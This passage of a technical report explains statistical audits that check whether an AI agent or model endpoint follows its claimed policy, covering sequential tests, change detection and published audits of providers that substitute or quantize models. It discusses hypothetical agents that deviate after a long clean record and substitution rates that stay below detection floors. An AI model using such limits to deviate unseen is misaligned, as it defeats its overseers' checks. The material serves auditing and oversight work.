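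Wald also found the average length of the test, using the fact that the average total evidence at the stopping point equals the average number of actions times the average evidence per action. If the agent follows Q, the test stops at about 13.7 nats nine times in ten and at about −2.3 nats otherwise, which averages 12.1 nats. The test therefore takes about 12.1/D(Q‖P) actions on average, the general minimum derived earlier. For the 60% coin, this is about 600 tosses, compared with 900 for the best fixed-length test. The test clears a fair coin after about 113 tosses on average. *Beyond boundaries* (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024), a survey of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, reports that Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that, when the actions are independent, no test with the same error rates has a shorter average length under either hypothesis.

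The test can be slow when the actual policy is neither P nor Q. If both error rates are one in a million and the coin lands heads 55% of the time, the evidence has almost no drift, and the test takes about 4,700 tosses on average, compared with 2,200 for the fixed-length test. The auditor doesn't have to check after every action, though. Lorden showed that three well-chosen batches are enough to match the average length of Wald's test when both error rates are very small.

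For an agent that stays in use, the lower limit makes little sense, because an agent that the auditor clears today can deviate tomorrow. Without it, the test becomes the one from the previous section, which accuses at ln(1/α), or 13.8 nats, and otherwise keeps reading. It takes about

ln(1/α) / D(Q‖P)

actions on average. Agrawal, Ram and Ramdas (2025), in *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests*, prove that for independent observations this is a minimum at every α for tests that are certain to catch a deviating agent eventually.

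### Why constant checking is safe with a fixed threshold

With a fixed threshold of t nats on the total evidence, the probability that a compliant agent ever reaches the threshold is at most e^−t, however often the auditor checks. The earlier proof for a log of fixed length still works if we group the logs by the action at which the evidence first reaches t nats. The groups don't overlap, so their probabilities under Q still add up to at most 1. The bound is a case of *Ville's inequality*, which Jean Ville proved in 1939 for gamblers. In a fair game, a gambler who starts with one dollar and can't go into debt has at most a one-in-a-million chance of ever holding a million dollars.

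The auditor's evidence is the logarithm of such a gambler's wealth, as in the earlier coin-toss example. Shafer, in *Testing by betting*, proposes reporting the wealth itself. In his view, a bet that multiplies its stake by 5 might deserve attention, and one that multiplies it by 100 or 1,000 might be conclusive. The auditor can stop, continue or change the bets after any action without weakening the guarantee, as long as each bet is fixed before the action it concerns.

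The actual false accusation rate is often below the guaranteed limit, because the wealth usually jumps past the threshold. For example, the agent in the earlier table takes the extra action once in 10,000 steps instead of once in a million. The auditor accuses it at the fourth occurrence, and the false accusation rate is about one in 4 million. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) analyses this gap and derives lower thresholds for auditors who commit to a maximum log length. An auditor who reads beyond that length may lose the guarantee.

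An *e-process* extends the same idea to a claim that allows more than one policy. It is a running score that is never negative and whose average is at most 1 at any stopping point, under every policy the claim allows. Ramdas and his co-authors picture it as many simultaneous games, one against each allowed policy, in which the gambler reports only the lowest of the resulting fortunes. Suppose the provider claims only that supplier A gets between 45% and 55% of the orders, and A really gets 60%. The nearest allowed policy is 55%, and the divergence from it is 0.0051 nats per order, compared with 0.0201 for a claim of exactly 50%. The average audit at α = one in a million therefore grows from about 690 orders to 2,700. Agrawal and colleagues show that no test can avoid this increase, because the divergence from the nearest allowed policy sets the minimum average number of orders.

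### When the deviation starts late

All these averages assume that the agent starts deviating at its first action. Suppose the agent with the extra action follows its claimed policy for a million actions before it starts to deviate. Each compliant action lowers the evidence by about 0.000094 nats on average, so the total is near −94 nats when the deviation starts. The evidence then rises by 0.00036 nats per action on average and takes about 300,000 more actions to reach 13.8. By then the agent has taken the extra action about 30 times. Every compliant action before the deviation lengthens this delay, so an agent with a long clean record would have the most time to do harm.

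E. S. Page published a simple remedy in 1954, the cumulative sum procedure, or CUSUM. It keeps a running total W but never lets it fall below zero:

W_n = max(0, W_{n−1} + evidence from action n)

The auditor accuses the agent when W reaches a threshold b. A clean record no longer counts in the agent's favour, so W is at zero or above when the deviation begins, and it then rises by D(Q‖P) per action on average. With a threshold of 13.8 nats, the auditor detects the deviation above after about 38,000 actions instead of 300,000. In practice it takes about 42,000, because the evidence again overshoots the threshold.

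A compliant agent will eventually be falsely accused, but the threshold of 13.8 nats now guarantees that false accusations are on average at least e^13.8, or about a million, actions apart. Suppose an auditor bets a new dollar before every action and reinvests all the winnings. If the agent complies, the bets are fair, so the auditor's average wealth equals the average number of dollars put in, even when the stopping point depends on the log. An auditor who stops on reaching a million dollars has therefore put in at least a million on average, which takes at least a million actions. CUSUM tracks only the most successful of these dollars, so it can't reach the threshold before the auditor's total does.

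How much this matters depends on how many agents the auditor watches. If 1,000 compliant agents each take 1,000 actions a day, the guarantee allows one false accusation per day. To limit the chance of any false accusation during an agent's first million actions to one in a million, the auditor must raise the threshold to 27.6 nats, because the deviation could have started at any of a million points. The delay then becomes about 76,000 actions, still a quarter of what the test without resets needs.

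Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, show that a higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but a longer delay. In their example, the average of a noisy signal rises by a tenth of a standard deviation after 500 observations. With a threshold of 2 nats, CUSUM raises the alarm 60 observations after the change, and with 1 nat it raises a false alarm at observation 112. The 60-observation delay was short by luck, because each observation after the change adds only 0.005 nats of evidence on average, and the average delay at that threshold is closer to 200.

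Nobody can improve much on CUSUM when both policies are known. Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, judged a procedure by its average delay in the worst case, over every moment at which the change could come and every log that could precede it. He showed that if false alarms are on average at least γ actions apart, the shortest possible worst-case delay approaches

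ln γ / D(Q‖P)

as γ grows, and that CUSUM reaches it. George Moustakides proved in 1986 that a slightly modified CUSUM is exactly optimal for every γ. Lorden's result assumes independent observations, but Tze Leung Lai later extended it to dependent ones, using the probability of each action given everything before it. This version suits an agent's log, as long as the average evidence per action settles to a stable value after the change. That condition would fail if, for example, the agent deviated only in a context that comes up once a year.

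Lorden's formula can overstate the wait considerably when each action carries little evidence. At a threshold of 13.8 nats, false alarms for the extra action are tens of billions of actions apart, not a million. An auditor who accepts one false alarm per million actions could accuse the agent the first time it takes the extra action, since the claimed policy takes it once per million actions. The average wait would then be 10,000 actions. For the tilt from 50% to 51%, a CUSUM tuned to one false alarm per million orders has a threshold of about 5.3 nats and needs about 22,000 orders to detect the change, while the formula gives 69,000. The formula becomes accurate only when false alarms are extremely rare.

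*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) applies Lorden's formula to a language model that starts to make things up partway through a reply. It estimates a divergence of 3.5 nats per token from 33 measured features, assuming that they follow normal distributions. With one false alarm per 100 tokens (γ = 100), this gives a minimum delay of about 1.3 tokens, which is only a rough guide because γ is so low.

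### Spreading bets over many suspects

The auditor has so far known Q, and without that knowledge a single guess is risky. If the auditor bets on a guessed policy G while the agent follows Q, the average evidence per action is

D(Q‖P) − D(Q‖G)

so a wrong guess costs D(Q‖G) on every action, for as long as the audit lasts. For the extra action, an auditor who guesses a rate of one in 100,000 when the true rate is one in 10,000 needs about 62,000 actions instead of 38,000. An auditor who guesses one in 1,000 loses evidence on average and will probably never accuse the agent. G expects ten times as many extra actions as the log contains, so P explains the log better than G does. Underestimating the deviation is much safer than overestimating it.

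Betting on several guesses at once is safer still. The auditor lists m candidate policies before reading the log and stakes 1/m of a dollar on each. If one candidate is right, its share grows at the same rate as a full dollar would, so the auditor needs at most ln m extra nats. With 1,000 candidates, that is 6.9 nats, or about 19,000 more actions to detect the extra action. Doubling the list to 2,000 adds another 1,900 actions. The auditor can also give larger shares to the candidates they think more likely, and a candidate with share w then needs at most ln(1/w) extra nats. Ramdas and colleagues warn that the auditor must fix the shares without looking at the data, since choosing them afterwards would bring back the problem of repeated testing.

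The auditor can add candidate starting dates for the deviation to the same list. These need not be exact, because starting 10,000 actions too early loses at most 0.94 nats of evidence for the extra action. One candidate date per 10,000 actions gives 100 dates in the first million, which adds 4.6 nats to the evidence needed. The table gives the average wait for the extra action, counted from the start of the deviation, when the agent deviates after at most a million compliant actions. In every row, the probability of ever falsely accusing a compliant agent is at most one in a million. The waits assume that the evidence reaches the threshold exactly, so real waits are somewhat longer.

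| What the auditor knows | Evidence to gain, nats | Actions after the deviation starts |
|---|---|---|
| Start and policy | 13.8 | 38,000 |
| Policy, and one of 100 start dates | up to 19.4 | up to 54,000 |
| Start, and one of 1,000 policies | 20.7 | 57,000 |
| One of 1,000 policies and one of 100 dates | up to 26.3 | up to 73,000 |
| Policy, but wrongly assumes a start at the first action, a million actions early | 108 | 300,000 |

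Knowing neither the date nor the policy roughly doubles the wait, while a confident mistake about the date multiplies it by eight.

Often the auditor suspects a kind of deviation, such as a tilt towards A of unknown size, rather than a finite list of policies. Then the candidates form a continuous range. After n actions, the log determines an unknown probability only to within about 1/√n, so there are about √n values that the auditor could tell apart, and ln √n is ½·ln n. A family with d unknown parameters therefore costs about

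(d/2)·ln n

nats, plus a constant. The same factor of √n appears in Bartroff and Tartakovsky's account of Lorden's tests for one unknown parameter.

For a coin with an unknown bias, the auditor can spread the stake evenly over all possible probabilities of heads. This amounts to betting before each toss that heads has probability (heads so far + 1)/(tosses so far + 2). For the 60% coin, the average test takes about 820 tosses, compared with about 690 if the auditor knows the bias. Adding 1 to the heads and 2 to the tosses also ensures that the auditor never loses the whole stake. If the auditor used the share of heads so far, a first toss that landed heads would give heads a probability of 100%. The first tail would then wipe out the stake, which Ramdas and colleagues call "betting the farm", and leave the auditor nothing to bet on later tosses.

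The auditor loses more evidence when there are more parameters to learn. Suppose the agent chooses between A and B in 1,000 contexts, visits each 1,000 times, and may have a different tilt in each. Learning every tilt uses up roughly 3,000 nats of evidence, hundreds of times the 13.8 needed for the verdict. If the auditor instead assumes that only one unknown context has a tilt, finding the context uses up 6.9 nats and learning its tilt about 3. The auditor therefore loses relatively little evidence by not knowing where a targeted deviation lies.

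The cost of an unknown size never quite disappears, however. Agrawal and colleagues hold the false accusation rate fixed and let the deviation shrink. For most deviations along such a sequence, the average length of any test that must eventually catch all of them is at least of the order

(1/D)·ln ln(1/D)

where D is the divergence from the claimed policy. The double logarithm grows very slowly, from 2.2 at D = 0.0001 to 3.1 at D = 10^−10, so it rarely affects a practical audit.

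### Testing without any suspects

Without a list or a family of suspects, the auditor can only ask whether the data fit P. Computer scientists call this *identity testing*. The test must accept data from P and reject data from any distribution that lies at least a total variation distance ε away from P. If P and the alternative are both known, the auditor needs on the order of 1/ε² observations in the hardest cases. If the alternative can be anything, and P is spread evenly over k outcomes, the number is of the order

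√k / ε²

This even case is called *uniformity testing*. *Which Distribution Distances are Sublinearly Testable?* (2017) credits Liam Paninski with the result and a matching lower bound, and Gregory and Paul Valiant with extending it to any P.

Such a test works by counting coincidences. Two tokens drawn at random from k equally likely ones match with probability 1/k. If the true distribution is uneven, matches are more common. For a distribution at distance ε from the even one, the differences in probability add up to 2ε in absolute value. The sum of their squares is smallest when every token has the same difference, so it is at least 4ε²/k. The probability of a match is therefore at least (1 + 4ε²)/k. Among n tokens there are about n²/2 pairs, which produce n²/(2k) matches on average, with a standard deviation of n/√(2k). The deviation adds at least 2n²ε²/k matches. In standard deviations,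 the surplus is

2√2·n·ε²/√k

so it becomes visible once n is of the order √k/ε². Paninski's own test uses the same principle but counts the tokens that appear exactly once, as *Differentially Private Testing of Identity and Closeness of Discrete Distributions* (2017) explains.

Suppose a vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, all equally likely under the claimed policy, and a model makes half of them slightly more likely, so that this half appears 51% of the time. The distance ε is then 0.01. If the auditor knows which half the model favours, they only have to detect a shift from 50% to 51%. This takes 91,000 tokens if the chance of a false accusation is one in a million and the chance of a miss is one in ten. If the auditor doesn't know, they can count matches, meaning pairs of identical tokens. For the same error rates, the surplus of matches has to reach about six standard deviations, which takes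 6.7 million tokens, 74 times as many. With a distance of 0.1, the two figures are about 900 and 67,000.

This is still far better than the figure the ln m formula gives. There are nearly 2^100,000 ways to choose the favoured half, so ln m is about 69,000 nats. At 0.0002 nats per token, the auditor would need almost 350 million tokens to offset that. The formula gives only an upper limit, which is much too high when the candidates overlap. A guess that gets somewhat more than half of the favoured tokens right also provides evidence of the deviation, and there are very many such guesses.

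Strict error rates are also relatively cheap here. An obvious way to make the test more reliable is to run it repeatedly and take a majority vote, which multiplies the data by about ln(1/δ) for an error rate of δ. *Optimal Identity Testing with High Probability* (2017) proves that the best test needs on the order of

[√(k·ln(1/δ)) + ln(1/δ)] / ε²

observations. For a large vocabulary, an error rate of one in a million costs a factor of about 3.7 instead of 13.8.

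Language models rarely give all tokens equal probability, which helps the auditor. Suppose that in some context the claimed policy gives one token a probability of 99% and splits the other 1% evenly among the rest, and that the actual policy differs by ε = 0.005, all of it within that 1%. The auditor can test the rare tokens separately. Among them the distance between the policies is 0.5, so the test needs on the order of 316/0.25, or 1,265, rare tokens, which takes about 126,000 draws. If the claimed policy were uniform over all tokens, the same ε would take about 12.6 million draws. The Valiants found how the required amount of data depends on the particular P. *Instance Optimal Learning* (2015) describes their result as one of the first of its kind.

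An auditor may need many more samples if the test should accept policies that differ slightly from P, for instance because of rounding in the provider's hardware. If "slightly" means a small total variation distance, the order of the sample size rises from √k to k/ln k, or from 316 to about 8,700 for the 100,000 tokens. If it means a small χ² divergence, the order stays at √k/ε². The χ² definition is stricter about rare tokens, because it divides each squared difference by the token's claimed probability. A provider whose rounding makes some very rare tokens several times too common might therefore fail under the χ² definition but pass under the total variation definition.

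The biggest obstacle for an auditor is that these results assume independent draws from one distribution. An agent's context changes at every step and may never occur twice, so an ordinary log often contains only one draw from each distribution. The auditor could send the same prompt many times, but then has to decide what counts as an outcome. If each whole reply is an outcome, k is very large, since even ten-token replies can take 10^50 forms, and the square root of that is 10^25. *Identity Testing for Stochastic Languages* (2025) handles distributions over strings of any length by cutting off very long strings and sampling conditionally, that is, from a chosen part of the distribution.

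### Rare and weak deviations

Between a precise list of suspects and no suspicion at all, the auditor may expect that a few actions among many are slightly odd, without knowing how many or how odd. The earlier table of odd actions in a million showed how their number trades off against their strength. The rule behind it is the *detection boundary*, which Yuri Ingster and later Jiashun Jin worked out. Out of n actions, n^(1−b) are odd, and their scores, defined as for that table, are higher by √(2r·ln n) standard deviations on average. A larger b makes odd actions rarer, and a larger r makes them stronger. As *Statistical Limits of Sparse Mixture Detection* (2021) states it, reliable detection in very long logs is possible when b is below

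- ½ + r, if r is at most ¼
- 1 − (1 − √r)², if r is between ¼ and 1

and impossible when b is above it.

The formula comes from counting high scores. Consider scores above √(2s·ln n), where s sets the cut-off. A compliant log contains about n^(1−s) of them, give or take n^((1−s)/2). Odd actions add about n^(1−b−(√s−√r)²) for a cut-off above their average. The surplus stands out when its exponent exceeds (1 − s)/2, which means

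b < ½ + s/2 − (√s − √r)²

The right side reaches its maximum, ½ + r, at s = 4r, which puts the cut-off at twice the average shift. Once r exceeds ¼, that cut-off would lie above nearly every score in a compliant log, so s = 1 is best and gives the second line. Weak deviations therefore show up as a surplus of moderately high scores, and stronger ones show up among the very highest.

Suppose 300 of a million actions are odd and score, on average, 2.6 standard deviations too high. They raise the log's average score by less than 0.8 of that average's standard deviation, which could easily be chance. But a compliant log has about 32 scores more than 4 standard deviations above the mean, and that count has a standard deviation of 5.6. The odd actions add about 24 more such scores, which puts the count more than four standard deviations above what compliance predicts.

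An auditor who doesn't know r or b can't calculate the best cut-off. David Donoho and Jin solved this with *higher criticism*, which tries all cut-offs and keeps the largest surplus. It first turns each score into a p-value, the probability that the claimed policy would produce a score at least that high, and sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, p_(1) to p_(n). The statistic is

HC = max over i of √n·(i/n − p_(i)) / √(p_(i)·(1 − p_(i)))

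Each term takes the difference between the actual and expected shares of p-values at or below p_(i) and divides it by the standard deviation. Higher criticism reaches the detection boundary even when the auditor doesn't know r or b, and Cai and Wu prove the same for a wide range of rare deviations whose scores don't follow normal distributions. In a compliant log, the maximum typically grows only like √(2·ln ln n), which is about 2.3 for a million actions, so the auditor loses little by trying every cut-off in very long logs.

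With higher criticism (HC), the auditor loses a lot by insisting on one false accusation in a million. The smallest p-value alone pushes HC above x with a probability of about 1/x², so the threshold would have to be about 1,000 instead of a few units. Leaving out the smallest p-values reduces the problem, but then the auditor has to check for single extreme actions separately. HC also detects only deviations that change the scores. If the score is the improbability of each action under P, an agent that favours one of two equally likely suppliers gets ordinary scores.

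## How many responses have audits of real language models needed?

Audits that use only the returned text have needed as few as 16 replies to catch a simulated provider that answers a tenth of its requests with the wrong model. That audit used a prompt to which two known models give very different answers. Other audits have missed such providers even after 400 replies, when they used ordinary requests and the auditor didn't know the provider's settings. Nearly all of these audits accept false accusation rates of 1% to 10%, far above the one in a million used so far in this report. They also test for a substitute model, which is easier to detect than a deviation confined to a few contexts.

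In an audit of a real language model, each action is a whole reply, and the agent is an *endpoint*, one provider's service for one model. The auditor pays for every reply, so a longer log makes the audit more expensive.

### How far apart real models are

The exact divergence between two models' replies is out of reach, as the first section explained, but the frequency of one telltale kind of reply gives a lower limit, because merging outcomes never raises the divergence. Cortinovis, Battaglia and Caron (2026), in *SLICE*, collected 28,000 replies from each of two sizes of the open model Qwen3 to a request for eight random digits. The smaller model, with 1.7 billion parameters, answered "0123456789" 95% of the time, although that is ten digits. The larger one, with 8 billion, never did, so by the rule of three its rate for this reply is probably below 3 in 28,000. If a provider serves the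 smaller model in place of the larger one, the divergence per reply is at least

0.95·ln(0.95/0.000107) + 0.05·ln(0.05/0.9999) ≈ 8.5 nats

Subtler changes leave less evidence. Many providers *quantize* a model, storing its weights with fewer bits to save memory. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, compared 4-bit and 16-bit versions of Qwen3 by asking for 16 random bits. Their method, IRIS, trains a classifier on features of the returned string, such as how often a bit repeats. A reply counts as a *tell* if it looks less typical of the claimed model than about 95% of that model's own replies. The table gives lower limits on the divergence, calculated from the reported rates of tells. Each rate for a quantized model is based on about 100 replies, so those rows are rough.

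| Claimed model | Actual model | Telltale replies, claimed | Telltale replies, actual | Divergence per reply, at least | Minimum log length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 1.7B | below 0.011% | 95% | 8.5 nats | 2 |
| Qwen3 4B, 16-bit | the same, 4-bit | about 5% | 100% | 3.0 | 5 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, 16-bit | the same, 4-bit | about 5% | 74% | 1.7 | 8 |
| Qwen3 0.6B, 16-bit | the same, 4-bit | about 5% | 35% | 0.43 | 28 |

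The last column is the earlier minimum of 12.1 nats divided by the divergence. If the provider changes the model for every request, a few replies can be enough to detect the change, even at the strict error rates used so far.

A change of temperature can be far smaller. Near temperature 1, moving it from T to T′ produces a divergence of about

D ≈ ½·(1/T′ − 1/T)²·V

where V is the variance of the log-probability of a reply. If V is 1, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.9 gives about 0.006 nats per reply, and the auditor needs at least 2,000 replies.

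The divergence also depends heavily on the question. When Zhang and colleagues asked models to flip a coin, a single H or T carried so little evidence that 48 replies couldn't reliably tell two sizes of Qwen3 apart. When they asked for 16 random bits, one reply was usually enough. In ordinary text, most tokens may contribute almost no evidence, as *Sparse but Critical* found for models changed by reinforcement learning. *API-TAIL* gives indirect evidence that the rest of the signal lies in rare tokens. In replies of up to 400 tokens, its audit detected a substitute 69% of the time when it used the whole vocabulary. It detected one 8% of the time when it used only the claimed model's 20 most probable tokens at each position, a limit many commercial services set when they report probabilities.

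### Comparing replies with a reference model

Gao, Liang and Guestrin gave text-only auditing its usual form in *Model Equality Testing* (2025). The auditor sends the same prompts to the endpoint and to a trusted copy of the claimed model, then tests whether the two sets of replies come from the same distribution. Their test uses the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD), which compares how similar replies are within each set and between the sets:

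MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2·E[k(x, y)]

Here x and x′ are replies from the endpoint, y and y′ are replies from the reference, and k measures the similarity of two strings. In the version that later audits use for comparison, k is based on the number of positions where two replies have the same token. According to *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, the test flagged public endpoints that deviated from the published model weights.

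This distance shrinks quickly when the provider substitutes only some of its replies. If a fraction ρ of replies comes from another model R, the endpoint's distribution differs from the claimed distribution P by ρ·(R − P), so MMD² is ρ² times its value for a complete substitution, or a hundredth of that value at ρ = 10%. The random error in an estimate of MMD² from n replies falls like 1/n, so the number of replies needed grows like 1/ρ².

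The Rank-based Uniformity Test needs only one reply from the endpoint per prompt, but it needs many from the reference model. It gives each token its rank in the reference model's list of likely next tokens, from 1 for the most probable, and averages the logarithms of the ranks over the reply. It then finds where the endpoint's average falls among those of the reference replies. If the endpoint serves the claimed model under the same settings, every position is equally likely, so the positions r, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, are uniform. The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures the departure from uniformity:

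ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ_i ((2i − 1)/(2n) − r_(i))²

where r_(1) to r_(n) are the positions for n prompts, in order. The paper rejects the claim when the p-value falls below 0.05. It chose the logarithm of the rank from five candidate scores by testing how well each told a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model from its 4-bit version, among other pairs. It reports higher detection rates than MMD against quantization, hidden jailbreaking prompts, further training and complete replacement, for the same number of paid replies.

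The number of prompts the rank test needs also grows as 1/ρ², where ρ is the fraction of replies substituted. In the best case for the auditor, every substituted reply ranks above all the reference replies. The average of ω² is then about 0.18 + nρ²/3 for small ρ, and the 5% threshold is 0.46. The average reaches the threshold after about 85 prompts with 10% substitution, and after about 8,500 with 1%. Real substitutes write many replies that rank in the middle, so detecting them takes more prompts than this.

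Zhang and colleagues ran adapted versions of both tests on six sizes of Qwen3. When the dishonest endpoint substituted every reply, the MMD test ranked it above an honest endpoint in 99% of comparisons after eight replies, and the rank test did so in 73%. When it substituted one reply in five, the rank test reached 63% after 32 replies, while IRIS reached 99.5%. The prompt asked for random bits, which suits IRIS better than it suits a test designed for natural requests.

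### Honest variation sets a floor

Both tests assume that the auditor can reproduce the claimed endpoint's settings. *API-TAIL* drops this assumption and tests whether any configuration an honest provider might use could have produced the replies. Each experiment covers 16 to 19 configurations with different temperatures, truncation rules, system prompts, numerical precisions and *penalties*, which make the model less likely to repeat tokens.

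The audit has the weights of the claimed model but gets only text from the endpoint. It scores each reply by its surprise:

z(T) = Σ_t [s_t(T) − H_t(T)] / √(Σ_t σ_t²(T))

Here s_t is the negative logarithm of the probability that the claimed model gives to token t at temperature T. H_t and σ_t² are the mean and variance of s_t when the claimed model chooses the token. Replies that the model wrote at temperature T therefore have scores that average about zero, with a standard deviation of about 1.

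The auditor then tries every temperature from 0.30 to 1.80 in steps of 0.01 and keeps the one at which the sum of the scores is closest to zero. This corrects for changes that make all replies somewhat more or less surprising, as an honest provider's settings do. A substitute model tends to write a few replies that remain surprising at any temperature, so the auditor counts the replies with scores above 3 and accuses the endpoint if the count exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, the auditor simulates honest audits under every listed configuration, finds the count that each configuration exceeds at most 5% of the time, and uses the largest of these counts.

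If honest scores followed a normal distribution, 200 replies would contain 0.27 scores above 3 on average. The worst honest configurations produce several such scores, so the actual thresholds are between 5 and 8. Auditors must tolerate that many atypical replies before they can accuse anyone.

The researchers tested the audit on 26 honest endpoints serving two open models, 17 for Qwen3.8-27B and 9 for Gemma-4-31B. They collected 143,955 replies in all. To simulate dishonest providers, they mixed real replies from substitutes into replies from the claimed model. The table shows the results for the main substitutes (the previous release of Qwen and a sibling of Gemma that is cheaper to run). The false accusation rate shown is that of the honest endpoint with the highest rate in the group.

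| Claimed model and length of reply | Atypical replies tolerated in 200 | Highest false accusation rate | Detected at 10% substitution, 200 requests | Detected at 10% substitution, 400 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, up to 30 tokens | 7 | 3.5% | 33% | 62% |
| Qwen, up to 400 tokens | 5 | 0.2% | 69% | 93% |
| Gemma, up to 30 tokens | 8 | 0.3% | 89% | 100% |
| Gemma, up to 400 tokens | 5 | 6.9% | 100% | 100% |

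The median detection rate across all 16 combinations of substitute, claimed model and reply length was 99% with 200 requests. Each audit cost less than $0.16 in fees and took two to eight minutes on one graphics processor.

With the same list of honest configurations and the same threshold rule, the MMD and rank tests detected none of the main substitutes at 10% substitution with 200 requests. The researchers ran this comparison only on short replies, with their own adaptations of both tests. To check whether two replies per prompt were too few for the MMD test, they also ran it on Qwen with ten from each side. It still detected neither of two substitutes, even at 25% substitution. A test has to ignore any difference as large as the gap between two honest configurations, and for these tests that gap was larger than the effect of a 10% substitution. *API-TAIL* has the same problem without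 its temperature step. With the temperature fixed at 1, its detection rate fell to zero in three of the four groups. The comparison doesn't show that the MMD and rank tests fail at their original task, where the auditor knows the settings.

A longer log can't always overcome this floor. Suppose 1% of the honest provider's replies are atypical, compared with 2% under the worst configuration on the auditor's list and 20% from a substitute. If the provider substitutes a fraction ρ of its replies, its rate of atypical replies is (1 − ρ)·1% + ρ·20%, which stays below 2% until ρ exceeds 5.3%. Below that fraction, the count never reliably exceeds what the auditor must accept from the worst honest configuration, whether the log contains 200 replies or 2 million. The same reasoning applies to the earlier example of a provider that claims a range of policies for supplier A, where only the divergence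 from the nearest allowed policy counts.

Shortening the list lowers the floor, but the audit then accuses more honest providers. When the researchers removed the five configurations with penalties, the audit accused the Qwen developer's own endpoint 27% of the time on short replies. In an earlier study they had found that this endpoint applies such a penalty. An endpoint that openly adds its own system prompt, a difference the list left out, failed 79% of audits on short replies and 99% on long ones. Zhang and colleagues compared providers of the same advertised model directly and found similar variation. With 80 replies per prompt from each provider, they could tell apart 14 of 15 pairs, including one in which both providers claimed 8-bit precision, so an auditor who treats every such difference as a deviation will accuse nearly every provider.

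When the substitute was the previous Qwen release, served from its developer's platform and writing long replies, the audit detected it at most 7% of the time, even at 25% substitution with 400 requests. When a third-party provider served the same release, the audit detected it 98% of the time at 25% substitution with only 200 requests. *API-TAIL* doesn't explain the difference, but detection evidently depends on how a provider serves the substitute as well as on which model it is.

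### Linear or quadratic scaling

By the earlier rules, halving the fraction of substituted replies should double the number of replies needed if each substituted reply is incriminating by itself, and quadruple it if substitution only changes how often common outcomes occur. Zhang and colleagues tested this by simulating 2,000 endpoints for each case, with at most 200 replies per endpoint. They used a betting test, an e-process that restarts for each endpoint and stops once the evidence reaches 3 nats. This threshold keeps the false accusation rate at or below 5%.

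| Substitute for Qwen3 8B | Average replies at 100% substitution | Average replies at 30% substitution | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another size of Qwen3 | 8 | 28 | 3.5 |
| A more distinct model | 17 | 68 | 4.0 |

Linear scaling predicts a ratio of 3.3, and quadratic scaling predicts 11. The test caught over 99% of these endpoints at 30% substitution. The divergence limits how fast any bet can grow, so detection after an average of 28 replies implies a divergence of at least about 0.11 nats per reply. At each substitute's rate, reaching a threshold of 13.8 nats, which allows one false accusation in a million, would take about 130 replies for the substitute in the first row and 310 for the other.

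The scaling is close to linear because some replies from the substitute are nearly impossible for the claimed model. If a fraction q of the substitute's replies are tells, the auditor only has to wait for the first one, which for a miss rate of β takes about

n ≈ ln(1/β) / (ρ·q)

replies. In a comparison of 17 commercial models, the median pair took about 64 replies at 5% substitution, 32 at 10%, 16 at 20% and 8 at 40%, exactly halving each time. That experiment measured how well a score ranked honest and dishonest endpoints, not how a test with a fixed false accusation rate performed. With the rate fixed at 1% or 5%, two smaller Qwen3 models followed nearly the same law, with the number of replies growing like ρ^−1.0 to ρ^−1.12.

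The third case in the betting experiment substituted the same model at a slightly different temperature. At 30% substitution, the test caught 0.95% of these endpoints within 200 replies and falsely flagged 0.45% of honest ones. Both versions produce the same strings with slightly different probabilities, so no single reply can prove a substitution, and the divergence of the mixture is ½·ρ²·χ², as for the unmarked deviations described earlier. With a temperature of 0.9 instead of 1 and a variance V of 1, it is about 0.00056 nats per reply. The auditor would need about 5,400 replies to accumulate even 3 nats, so 200 were far too few. Zhang and colleagues regard temperature changes as outside their audit's purpose, since they want to find providers who save money with a cheaper model. An auditor checking whether an agent follows its claimed policy can't dismiss them so easily.

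Linear scaling requires many reference replies before the audit begins, because an auditor who accuses an endpoint after a single tell must first know that the claimed model almost never produces one. By the rule of three, 1,000 reference replies without a tell support an audit of only 16 replies at a 5% false accusation rate, and 10,000 support one of 166. For a false accusation rate of one in a million, an audit of 100 replies would need about 300 million reference replies.

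Waiting for several tells requires far fewer responses. In the eight-digit example, with a reference sample of 28,000 replies, three occurrences of "0123456789" are enough for a one-in-a-million false-alarm rate. If the provider substitutes the smaller model 10% of the time, about 55 replies give a 90% chance of seeing three.

If the auditor can't make the honest rate of tells negligible, quadratic scaling returns. The test that Zhang and colleagues recommend for practical use allows for a measurable honest rate and checks whether tells exceed it. With 80 replies, it detected 30% of endpoints at 10% substitution, 67% at 20% and 85% at 30%. These figures cover only the 218 of 272 model pairs that had passed a check for sufficiently different replies. The false accusation rate averaged 1.7% but reached 56% for one pair, because the sample used to set its honest rate happened to contain no tells.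 A stricter test cut the average to 0.65% but also cut detection at 30% substitution to 78%. Some pairs remained indistinguishable with 80 replies. For example, the test never detected GPT-4o mini answering 30% of the requests meant for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

*API-TAIL*'s results also look quadratic, even though the audit counts individual atypical replies. Halving the substituted fraction required about four times as many requests for a similar detection rate. When the substitute was one Qwen sibling and replies were short, the audit detected 47% of endpoints with 100 requests at 10% substitution and 49% with 400 requests at 5%. The corresponding rates were 19% and 17% for the previous Qwen release, and 56% and 51% for the Gemma sibling. The audit tolerates more atypical replies as the number of requests rises, so the surplus from substitution has to be distinguishable from the normal variation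 in an honest endpoint's count.

### Estimating the substituted fraction

A yes-or-no verdict doesn't tell a customer how much substitution took place. Cortinovis and colleagues give a range for the substituted fraction that the auditor can check after every reply. For each candidate fraction θ, the auditor simulates K replies from a provider that substitutes exactly that fraction, by sampling from both models. A score T compares the real reply with the simulated ones:

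E = (K + 1)·T(real reply) / [T(real reply) + Σ_j T(simulated reply j)]

If θ is the true fraction, the real reply is another draw from the same distribution, so E averages exactly 1 whatever the score. The auditor multiplies the values of E over the log and drops θ once the product reaches 10. The probability that the remaining range ever excludes the true fraction is at most 10%. A poor score makes the range wider but doesn't break this guarantee. The best score is the likelihood ratio between the true fraction and θ. The researchers estimated it both from counts of replies and with a small neural network, and the results were almost identical.

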